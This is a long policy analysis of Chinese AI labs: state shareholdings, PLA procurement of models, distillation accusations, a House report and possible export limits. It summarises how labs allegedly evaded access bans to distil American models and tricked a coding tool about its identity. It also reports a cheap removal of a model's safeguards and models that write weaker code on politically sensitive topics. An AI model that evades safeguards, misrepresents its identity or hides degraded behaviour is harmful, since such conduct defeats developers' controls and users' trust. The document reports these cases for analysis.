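Weibo, a social media company, disclosed in its filings to American investors that a state-backed company bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020. The purchase gave the state-backed company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and to veto certain decisions about content. Another state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and also named one of three directors. In January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China had taken 1% of an Alibaba media unit.

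The Chinese state already holds golden shares in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both build frontier models. The known ones are in news, video and social media businesses. A state director who oversees a news app has no obvious say in whether Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen4-Max, but could pass an official request to colleagues elsewhere in the group.

The National AI Fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share because it is small, state-owned and in a better position than anyone else's. But an ordinary vote does not let the fund block decisions, and accounts of the June round mention neither a board seat nor a veto. No public record shows a golden share in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, though a private agreement could contain such terms. Weibo's golden share is well documented because American securities law required the company to disclose it, and DeepSeek has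 no comparable duty yet.

### Foreign money and the Manus case

State money has become more important partly because Chinese labs now find it harder to raise money from Americans. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred American investors from backing Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. The ban covers models built exclusively for military or intelligence use, and general models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Investors must notify the Treasury about deals involving somewhat smaller models. The rules exempt publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy Zhipu or MiniMax stock in Hong Kong. But an American venture fund could not safely join a private funding round at Moonshot without first finding out how much computing power Moonshot used to train its models.

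Beijing then added its own barrier. In late April 2026, according to Lazarus, the planning commission quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance. It did not publish a rule, so the instruction's exact wording and reach are unknown. Lazarus compares this to a permission slip that works much like a ban. That may be too strong, since officials can grant permission, but investors who must wait for two governments will often put their money elsewhere.

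Lazarus traces the instruction to the agent start-up Manus, which began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to a takeover by Meta for about US$2 billion. In late April 2026, after a review, the planning commission's foreign-investment office prohibited the takeover and told the parties to withdraw from it. Such an order is hard to carry out fully once engineers and code have moved. But other founders learned from it that moving to Singapore does not put a company with Chinese roots beyond Beijing's reach.

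No state body needed shares in Manus to block its sale. If Beijing's main worry is that a foreign company might buy DeepSeek, its existing power to block such a sale is a stronger tool than a 0.39% vote.

The corporate structures that used to bring in foreign money are also changing. Most of these start-ups began with an offshore holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, above the Chinese business. WireScreen reports that regulators are pressing companies to drop this arrangement. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same before a Hong Kong listing.

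Chinese state investment in AI started growing well before these restrictions on American capital, though they may have sped it up. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

### Subsidy, influence or control?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party see the money as a subsidy. In the foreword to their joint report, they write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. This lets the labs charge prices that American companies struggle to match.

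DeepSeek's second round does not look like a subsidy in the strict sense, which is money on terms that a private investor would refuse. China Mobile paid the same price per unit as Tencent, and neither got votes. Private investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek would sell, so other buyers would probably have taken much of the state's 27% if the state had not invested. The National AI Fund supplied only about 2 billion of the 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in the two rounds.

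The committees' claim is more plausible for labs with fewer willing investors, and for support that doesn't involve buying shares. A city that rents computing power to a lab below cost is subsidising it, even if the city owns no shares in it. About 30 billion yuan of state-backed money buys chips whether or not it was invested on market terms. Beijing can want both a return and a stronger domestic industry, and an investment in DeepSeek could serve both aims.

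There is also some evidence that state money buys influence. The Next Web notes that state-backed investors usually bring more than capital, including access to customers close to the state. China Mobile and China Telecom run large cloud businesses and could sell DeepSeek's models to ministries and state companies. A lab that depends on such customers will care what they want, even if they have no vote. But state-owned shareholders also have their own business interests. CITIC Securities, for instance, is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing and would earn fees from it.

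The state's stakes are less useful as a source of information. The National AI Fund has the right to inspect records, but the much larger state investors in the partnership reportedly received little information before they invested. Officials could learn more about a dangerous model by using their existing powers to request information.

People who see state investment as a first step towards control can point to the trend. In June the state was the only outside investor with a vote. By November its share of the new money had risen from 2% to 27%, and the National AI Fund had apparently added to its stake. Foreign investors, who might have balanced the state's influence, face restrictions from both governments. ByteDance and Weibo also show that a 1% stake can be enough if it carries special rights.

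The terms of the second round count against this view. If the state investors had wanted control, an oversubscribed round in which Liang wanted 100 billion yuan was a good moment to ask for votes or a board seat. Instead, state-owned companies accepted a structure that left Liang with a larger share of the votes than before, and the state investor that objected withdrew. Officials may have felt no need to press for rights in a company they can already regulate, but that would also mean they do not expect to control it through the shares.

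The evidence on DeepSeek best fits industrial policy on commercial terms, with a modest right to information for one fund. Moonshot's scattered state holdings look even more like ordinary investing. This judgement could be wrong, because no outsider has seen the shareholder agreements.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027, which could reveal some of the terms of its state funding. The prospectus should describe the company's board, main shareholders, government grants and large contracts with related companies. Large grants, or computing power sold by state companies below the market price, would support the view that the state is subsidizing DeepSeek. A board seat for the National AI Fund would suggest that the state has influence over the company. A state veto over releasing models, selling the company or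 replacing its chief executive would be evidence of control, as would any change that took the partnerships' votes away from Liang.

A listing could also help show why the fund invested. Selling at a profit afterwards would suggest that it wanted the return. To list, DeepSeek must become a joint-stock company, in which only shareholders who have held at least 3% for 180 days have a legal right to inspect the account books. The fund holds about an eighth of that, so it would lose this right. If it negotiates a replacement, it probably invested partly to get information.

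## Do the Chinese state and military use these models, and how have other governments reacted?

Chinese officials and soldiers use these models. Local governments use DeepSeek in their offices, and PLA units have asked suppliers for DeepSeek-based systems for translation, drone control and hacking exercises. It is much less clear whether the labs themselves help. American officials say DeepSeek does, but have not published proof. Other governments have mostly responded by keeping Chinese AI off official devices, and the United States has no general ban.

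### Downloading, buying and working together

A state body can get a lab's model in three ways. It can download the public weights, possibly without the lab knowing. It can buy a service from the lab, such as API access or technical support. Or it can work with the lab, for example by having the lab's engineers adapt a model to a military task. Only a purchase or joint work shows that the lab is involved.

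Officials can download these models, which is enough to explain much of the state's use of them. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI civil servants" based on DeepSeek to help with paperwork and residents' requests. DeepSeek's permissive licence allowed the district to do this without asking the company.

Military buyers often get these models through a contractor, which downloads the weights, installs them on the army's computers and sells the finished system. The army's tender mentions DeepSeek, but DeepSeek receives no money and may not know about the sale. A downloaded model also suits secret military networks better than a hosted service, because those networks are normally cut off from the internet.

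Researchers linked to the PLA have also used an American model, Meta's open-weight Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had built a military chatbot on it, and Meta said it had not authorised the use. A military paper that uses DeepSeek is not evidence that the company is helping the Chinese army, just as the chatbot was not evidence that Meta was.

### What the military's own records show

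Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025. Reuters saw a dozen 2025 PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studied several hundred tenders and found that those mentioning DeepSeek became more frequent during the year.

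Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has the largest collection, and its researchers have reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from three years. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several of the requests.

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
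- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China, to model infrared and electromagnetic signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and for a model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

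The DeepSeek model named in the May request has 70 billion parameters, so it was probably DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama. If so, a Chinese military laboratory wanted to run a partly American model on American chips.

The same team's later article in *Foreign Affairs* also describes AI experiments in tracking ships and selecting targets at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

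A tender shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it got. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is already deploying the labs' models, but they also accept that public documents cannot support broad claims about how far it has adopted military AI. They argue for tighter chip controls, which gives them a reason to stress the threat. Even so, the tenders are good evidence of intent because they are specific and come from the PLA itself.

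Claims about performance are less trustworthy. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours, which would require the planners to assess a scenario every 17 seconds without a break. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied the PLA's interest in generative AI for intelligence work, warns that developers and sellers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

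### Do the labs help the army?

The main allegation that DeepSeek itself is involved began with one unnamed person. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond open access to its models. According to the version in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also made these claims:

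- DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.
- Procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times.
- DeepSeek shared user information with the Chinese surveillance apparatus.
- DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

The 150 references could all come from contractors who had downloaded the model. DeepSeek would have to supply technology services itself, but Reuters' account gives no contract, date or institution for them. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official would not say whether the shell companies had succeeded. DeepSeek did not answer questions about privacy or chips, and two Chinese ministries did not respond. Nvidia said its review showed that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. Liang's later remark to investors about "noncompliant cards"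 makes the chip allegation more believable, but it is not evidence for the military one.

A State Department spokesperson repeated the charge on the record in October 2025. In December, Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025) and other Republicans in Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies. They cited procurement records and earlier American reporting, according to Particle News' *Republican chairs urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi, BOE to Section 1260H*. These statements may all rest on a single intelligence assessment, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

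In January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Later military use is a loose standard for tying a company to the Chinese military, since it can implicate even an American chipmaker.

Alibaba faced a similar accusation in November 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that the company helped the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false, and the newspaper could not verify them. The claims were more about the company's data and technical help than about its Qwen models.

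A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee has an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", the branch of the PLA that handles cyber operations. The public annex is less than a page long, and its title does not show whether the force downloaded a Zhipu model, bought one or worked with the company. A download would be unsurprising, since GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. The US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

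The PLA therefore almost certainly uses downloaded models. It plausibly also pays for services, at least from DeepSeek, but the claim that it works jointly with the labs still depends on officials who have not shown their evidence.

The US military has closer links with American labs than the PLA has with Chinese ones, and it is more open about them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters noted that China's work on target recognition and battlefield decisions is similar to American efforts, and the US military was aiming to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. No similar dispute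 between a Chinese lab and the PLA has become public, and a Chinese lab would have less chance of winning one because it has a legal duty to assist intelligence work.

### Did Chinese labs train on American models?

American officials also accuse the labs of taking capabilities from American rivals by distillation, which means training on the outputs of the rivals' models. The most detailed accusation is in an 8 September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ByteDance is not on the list, which is consistent with its researchers' statement that they decided against distilling.

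According to the agencies, a lab first gets around the American companies' ban on users in China by buying access through resellers called "transfer stations" or sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It then sends huge numbers of requests, often asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step, and uses the answers as training examples. Software switches routes when the American company blocks one, and checks whether the company has started deliberately spoiling its answers. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

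Parts of the advisory are questionable. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined several campaigns in one list. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published as open weights under a permissive licence, so it is hard to call using that model an intrusion.

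The American companies have more direct evidence because they can see their own logs. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

It is hard to tell from such numbers whether distillation was the core of a lab's method or a useful extra. If each of the 16 million exchanges were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But labs use this kind of material late in training, when a small set of good examples can change a model a great deal.

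DeepSeek has addressed the accusation for only one model, R1, and one kind of data. In exchanges with reviewers of its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the underlying model had learned from web pages that may have contained AI-written text.

China's foreign ministry responded to US allegations about AI distillation by telling the United States to stop "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, but mainly argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses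 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, and the advisory calls it legitimate. But the American complaint is about fake accounts and violated terms of use, which the ministry's argument does not address. The ministry's charge of a double standard is stronger, because American labs built their models partly on other people's work without asking permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

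Even the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of the original American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. An analyst quoted by ASIS, a security-industry association, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

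In October Anthropic said new defences had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This allows a better test of how heavily the Chinese labs depend on distillation. If they depend on it as much as the agencies believe, and other American companies introduce similar defences, the Chinese labs' progress should slow in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after the change, too soon to show any effect.

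### The House report of 20 November 2026

The two House committees brought these concerns together in a 50-page report, "Beijing's AI Playbook". Its case studies were three American companies: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and researchers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives most of the detail behind the five findings.

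1. **American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that use is hard to track.** Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen in customer support, where an assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model, on one of Moonshot's, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognised it.
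2. **Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.** In the ranking that the committees used, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. **Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models.** The committees rely on the September advisory here. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese labs about $500 million of training data a year.
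4. **Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent.** The committees cite a government order to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", as well as state support for the labs. They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
5. **The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.** Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

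The committees make 12 recommendations. They want the United States to build its own open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically and set a standard for recording where a model comes from. Software suppliers would provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government use. They also propose sharing threat information, penalising distillation and working with allies.

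The report comes from legislators who are arguing for these policies. Both chairmen are Republicans, and they stated much of their conclusion at the start. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) already described the companies' choices as a threat to critical infrastructure. The committee's November press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages and found no allegation in them that the three companies had broken a law.

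Some of the committees' evidence weakens the claim about addiction. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into more than trivial use, but told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately. Replacing one model inside a larger system might take up to six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen open their report by comparing Chinese models to Huawei telephone equipment, but replacing the models would be inconvenient rather than nearly as hard as replacing the equipment in a national network. Washington eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

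The comparison with Huawei also fails for data. Huawei's customers depended on it for maintenance and updates, while Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States and sends nothing to Alibaba. The comparison works better for hidden behaviour, because companies can rename a model and build it into many products, as nearly happened with Composer 2.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The company suggested that political training might have caused this by accident, which makes bad intent hard to prove. Insecure code is a good reason to keep a model out of a power station whether or not anyone planned it, but the committees' case against Beijing depends partly on motive.

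The committees' finding that China is pursuing a strategy of dependence is also only partly convincing. Chinese officials promote open source abroad, but Liang gave commercial reasons for openness in his private talk to investors, and a lab can offer low prices without orders from Beijing. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees with the committees. He told Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) that China was using state policy and money to kill competition, and that companies would always put cost ahead of security.

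The finding on cost is the best supported. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, also describes Chinese developers offering open-weight models in early 2026 at a fraction of American prices. If price and quality explain the demand, a competitive American alternative would reduce it more than warnings about Beijing would.

### Which restrictions are in force?

Governments began restricting DeepSeek's app soon after R1 made the company famous in January 2025. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that restricted the app, mostly on government devices. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it. South Korea went further in February 2025 and stopped new downloads over the app's handling of personal data, but allowed them again that April after DeepSeek made changes.

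In mid-October 2026 Zhou found no broad American ban on Chinese open-weight models and no new Entity List action over distillation. The House chairmen were still asking for a ban across federal systems in late November. A defence law from December 2025 already requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The Senate's version of the next defence law would extend the Pentagon's ban to at least ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", which are made by retraining, merging or distilling a banned model.

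A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Another bill is meant to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

| Measure | Latest known status | Main risk it addresses |
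|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek limits in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea | Adopted in early 2025; South Korea's halt to downloads has ended | Data |
| NASA and US Navy instructions to staff | Issued in early 2025 | Data |
| Removal of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | US law since December 2025 | Data, hidden behaviour |
| Zhipu on the US Entity List | Since January 2025 | Military use of American technology |
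| Wider Pentagon ban, including derivative models | Senate proposal, October 2026 | Hidden behaviour, dependence |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Data, hidden behaviour, dependence |
| Bill to promote American open models | Before Congress, September 2026 | Dependence |

Bans on the DeepSeek app deal well with the risk that the Chinese state obtains users' data. The company stores that data in China, where the authorities can demand it, so an official who pastes a draft treaty into the chatbot sends the text there. An agency that runs the model's weights itself avoids this risk.

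Hidden behaviour, such as writing weak code on certain subjects, is part of a model's weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. A procurement ban keeps it out of government only if the buyer knows which model a product contains. Suppliers can easily leave out this information, as Composer 2 shows, which is why the committees want a bill of materials. The rule on derivative models would be especially hard to enforce, because a model trained on another model's answers may show no clear sign of its origin.

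Companies that use Chinese models depend on China partly for future versions. If Beijing stopped exports, the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers would still work, but Airbnb might never get a better version. American alternatives would directly reduce this dependence. Reflection AI, a US start-up with about $800 million from Nvidia, released its first open-weight model in October. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences against distillation reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models.

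These measures do little to prevent misuse. Rules for Pentagon software suppliers and federal staff do not stop criminals from using GLM-5.3 for hacking. No government can recall the weights, either. Washington could order American websites to delete the files, but copies would remain on private computers and on sites in other countries. The Entity List restricts what Zhipu can buy from American suppliers, but it does not affect models Zhipu has already released.

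## Would Beijing restrict open release or take control of a lab?

Beijing could stop a Chinese lab from publishing its next model, though no government can recall weights that are already public. Officials reportedly discussed limits on new releases with the labs in the summer of 2026. In October they proposed much milder export rules, promising near-instant approval for open releases. A state takeover of a lab looks less likely than new limits on release because it would cost more and officials can already stop a release, a sale or a stock market listing without it.

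### Four forms of oversight

Oversight of the labs could take four forms, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | Who would run it | Nearest Chinese precedent | Sign that it had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs police themselves and keep officials informed | The labs' own committees, reporting to the CAC and the industry and commerce ministries | Two-day reporting of software flaws; export registration since October 2026 | A published duty to report dangerous test results before release |
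| The state tests models before release | The CAC or the industry ministry, probably with research institutes doing the tests | The CAC's content test for chatbots | An official pass mark for hacking or biology, or a state test that delays a release |
| Labs withhold weights, and only approved domestic users get dangerous abilities | The commerce ministry for exports; the industry ministry or MSS for vetting users | MiniMax's restricted release of M4 | A refused licence for an open release, or an official list of approved users |
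| The state directs or absorbs a lab | The Party leadership, acting through ministries | Golden shares; the 2018 takeover of the insurer Anbang | State-appointed managers, a state veto, or a founder's loss of voting control |

Self-policing is closest to how things work now, and officials have recently begun to hear more from the labs. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. If so, at least two labs registered open releases even though the temporary rule does not mention such releases. Officials may not learn much from this, because the answers about recipient, destination and price reveal little when anyone can download the weights for free, and the items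 listed in the announcement do not include a hacking score.

Under state testing, a lab would give testers a finished model, with its filters off, some weeks before release. The testers would check, for example, whether it could take over a simulated company network, and a regulator would then decide whether the lab could publish it. Unlike the CAC's chatbot test, this test would have to apply to the publication of weights.

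The safety benchmark that the authorities began building in July could become such a test. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws on Bloomberg, describes broader plans for standards covering the whole life of an AI system and for legislation on resources such as computing power. It gives no timetable.

Legal experts have already sketched a system for withholding weights. At a roundtable in May, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Labs would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or allowed to offer them only within China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the roundtable. The restricted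 models would have customers. Zhou Hongyi, who founded 360, a security company that sells to the Chinese government, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos.

Published weights are hard to keep inside one country. A download site can block foreign addresses, but a single user in China can repost the files. Nationality is difficult to check even for a hosted service. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. To keep a model domestic, a Chinese lab would therefore have to host it and check users' identities, or give the weights only to institutions with a lot to lose from a leak.

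The state could leave a lab's founder in place and direct the lab by setting its research goals and deciding how many chips it gets. Or it could absorb the lab by moving its shares and staff into a state company or institute. China did something similar in finance in February 2018, when the insurance regulator took over Anbang, a private insurer whose chairman was being prosecuted for fraud. The regulator later moved much of the business into a new company with state shareholders.

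### What have officials reportedly considered?

On 7 July 2026, Reuters published the first detailed report of planned limits. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the authorities had met top technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, over the past month about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the planning commission attended.

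The more specific claims have fewer sources. Two people said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Only one said officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as national-security offences and setting new limits on who can fund AI start-ups. The sources did not know whether or when any restrictions would take effect. The ministries and companies did not respond.

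Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a more precise proposal, citing two people involved in the discussions. The commerce ministry had talked to the same three companies about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting overseas customers use hosted models, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) described the regulators as still consulting. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* mentions industry warnings against tighter controls.

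When the ministries published the October draft, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said they had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies beforehand, which is good support for the leaked claim that talks took place. The draft also keeps foreign access to hosted models, as the *Financial Times* had reported. But it does not limit foreign downloads, since the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. Officials may have dropped the idea of limiting downloads after the companies objected, or they may only have been exploring it.

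They could also return to it easily. Exporters would still need a licence under automatic licensing, so China's Ministry of Commerce could start reviewing applications properly without waiting for a new AI law. Under the temporary rule, the ministry can already extend registration to other kinds of export by issuing a notice. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the draft as aimed at the best models, which a stricter policy would cover first.

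Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, predicted in July that as open-weight models approached the risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (quoted in Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since met that condition in cyber, performing about as well as Mythos 5 in British tests, yet Moonshot published its weights in November without any visible obstacle. The British results appeared a month after the release, though, so the next model of that strength will be a better test of the forecast.

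### The case for staying open

Openness helps Chinese models spread abroad. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls their popularity a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world depend on Chinese technology, especially while there is no cheap, open American alternative. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* places openness, alongside performance, near the top of the factors developers weigh. Webster adds that foreigners who build on Qwen may also buy Chinese cloud services and think better of China.

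Officials have mostly acted in line with this argument. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage open source, and the October draft made an exception for it. But Webster warns against treating Xi's sentence as settled policy. Xi's phrase goes back to a 2017 plan that predates today's language models, and his next point was about security and control. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it has a large cloud business to promote. The company evidently doubted that free weights for its best model would bring in enough customers.

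Free weights also spread AI within China. A factory or a district government can install a model without paying the lab or sending data outside, and a lab with too few chips to serve everyone can let others run the model on their own machines. The lab loses income this way. DeepSeek, for example, earns nothing from companies that install its models themselves, according to ChinaTalk. A government that wants AI in every industry therefore has more reason to favor free weights than a lab's investors do. But the state could get most of this benefit by licensing models only to Chinese users, so spreading AI within China is a weaker argument for releasing weights worldwide.

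The prestige China gains from open models is harder to measure. DeepSeek's R1 showed foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the day before Xi's conference speech in Shanghai, and DigiChina called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. If it was, officials saw an open model as something to show off. If investigators traced a major attack to a Chinese model, that publicity would become embarrassing.

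The argument that openness helps defenders comes more from the labs than from the government. DeepSeek says outsiders can inspect an open model, and Zhipu's founder says broad participation makes AI more secure. In October the commerce ministry said easier terms for open source were meant to build an open-source ecosystem and encourage international exchange, but it did not mention inspection. Officials may accept the security argument, but there is little sign that it shapes their decisions.

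### The case for closing

Misuse at home is the most obvious reason to restrict weights. A criminal in China can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as anyone else and could use it against Chinese hospitals and banks. In October the commerce ministry cited the danger of non-state groups to justify an export rule, but someone in Chengdu who downloads a model from a Chinese website isn't exporting anything. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had worried its own developer, was still available for download that month. If misuse at home were driving policy, a rule on publishing weights within China would naturally come from the CAC or the police ministry, and neither is known to have issued one.

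In August, Webster thought cyber risk could eventually change Beijing's mind but had not yet done so. One reason for calm was the British and American finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. That reassurance does not apply to K3's successor. Officials could have known this before the British tests, because Moonshot's own results had shown that the released model kept most of its hacking ability. They either accepted the risk or did not look closely.

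Officials have done more to protect an advantage. The ministry responsible for trade ran the July talks, and the *Financial Times*' sources described the aim as keeping advanced technology and star start-ups out of Western hands. Chinese investigators have also been checking whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad broke export-control law, according to Potkin. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in July that it was unclear whether the talk of controls came from concern about how AI systems behave or from fear of leaking know-how. The October draft suggests fear of leaking know-how, since it does not restrict API access.

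This reason for closing models gets stronger as Chinese models improve. American labs learn little from published Chinese models that are several months behind their own. If a Chinese model took the lead, its weights would be worth much more to a rival. Officials might then hold back only the newest model and allow its release once others had caught up. The ministry's promise to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue would suit such a policy, but no official has proposed one.

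Webster doubts that political security is the most likely reason for a crackdown, even though it is the first risk on Chen Yixin's list. A dissident with an open model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, where users must prove their identity and officials can trace them. The best models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and their training includes some political discipline.

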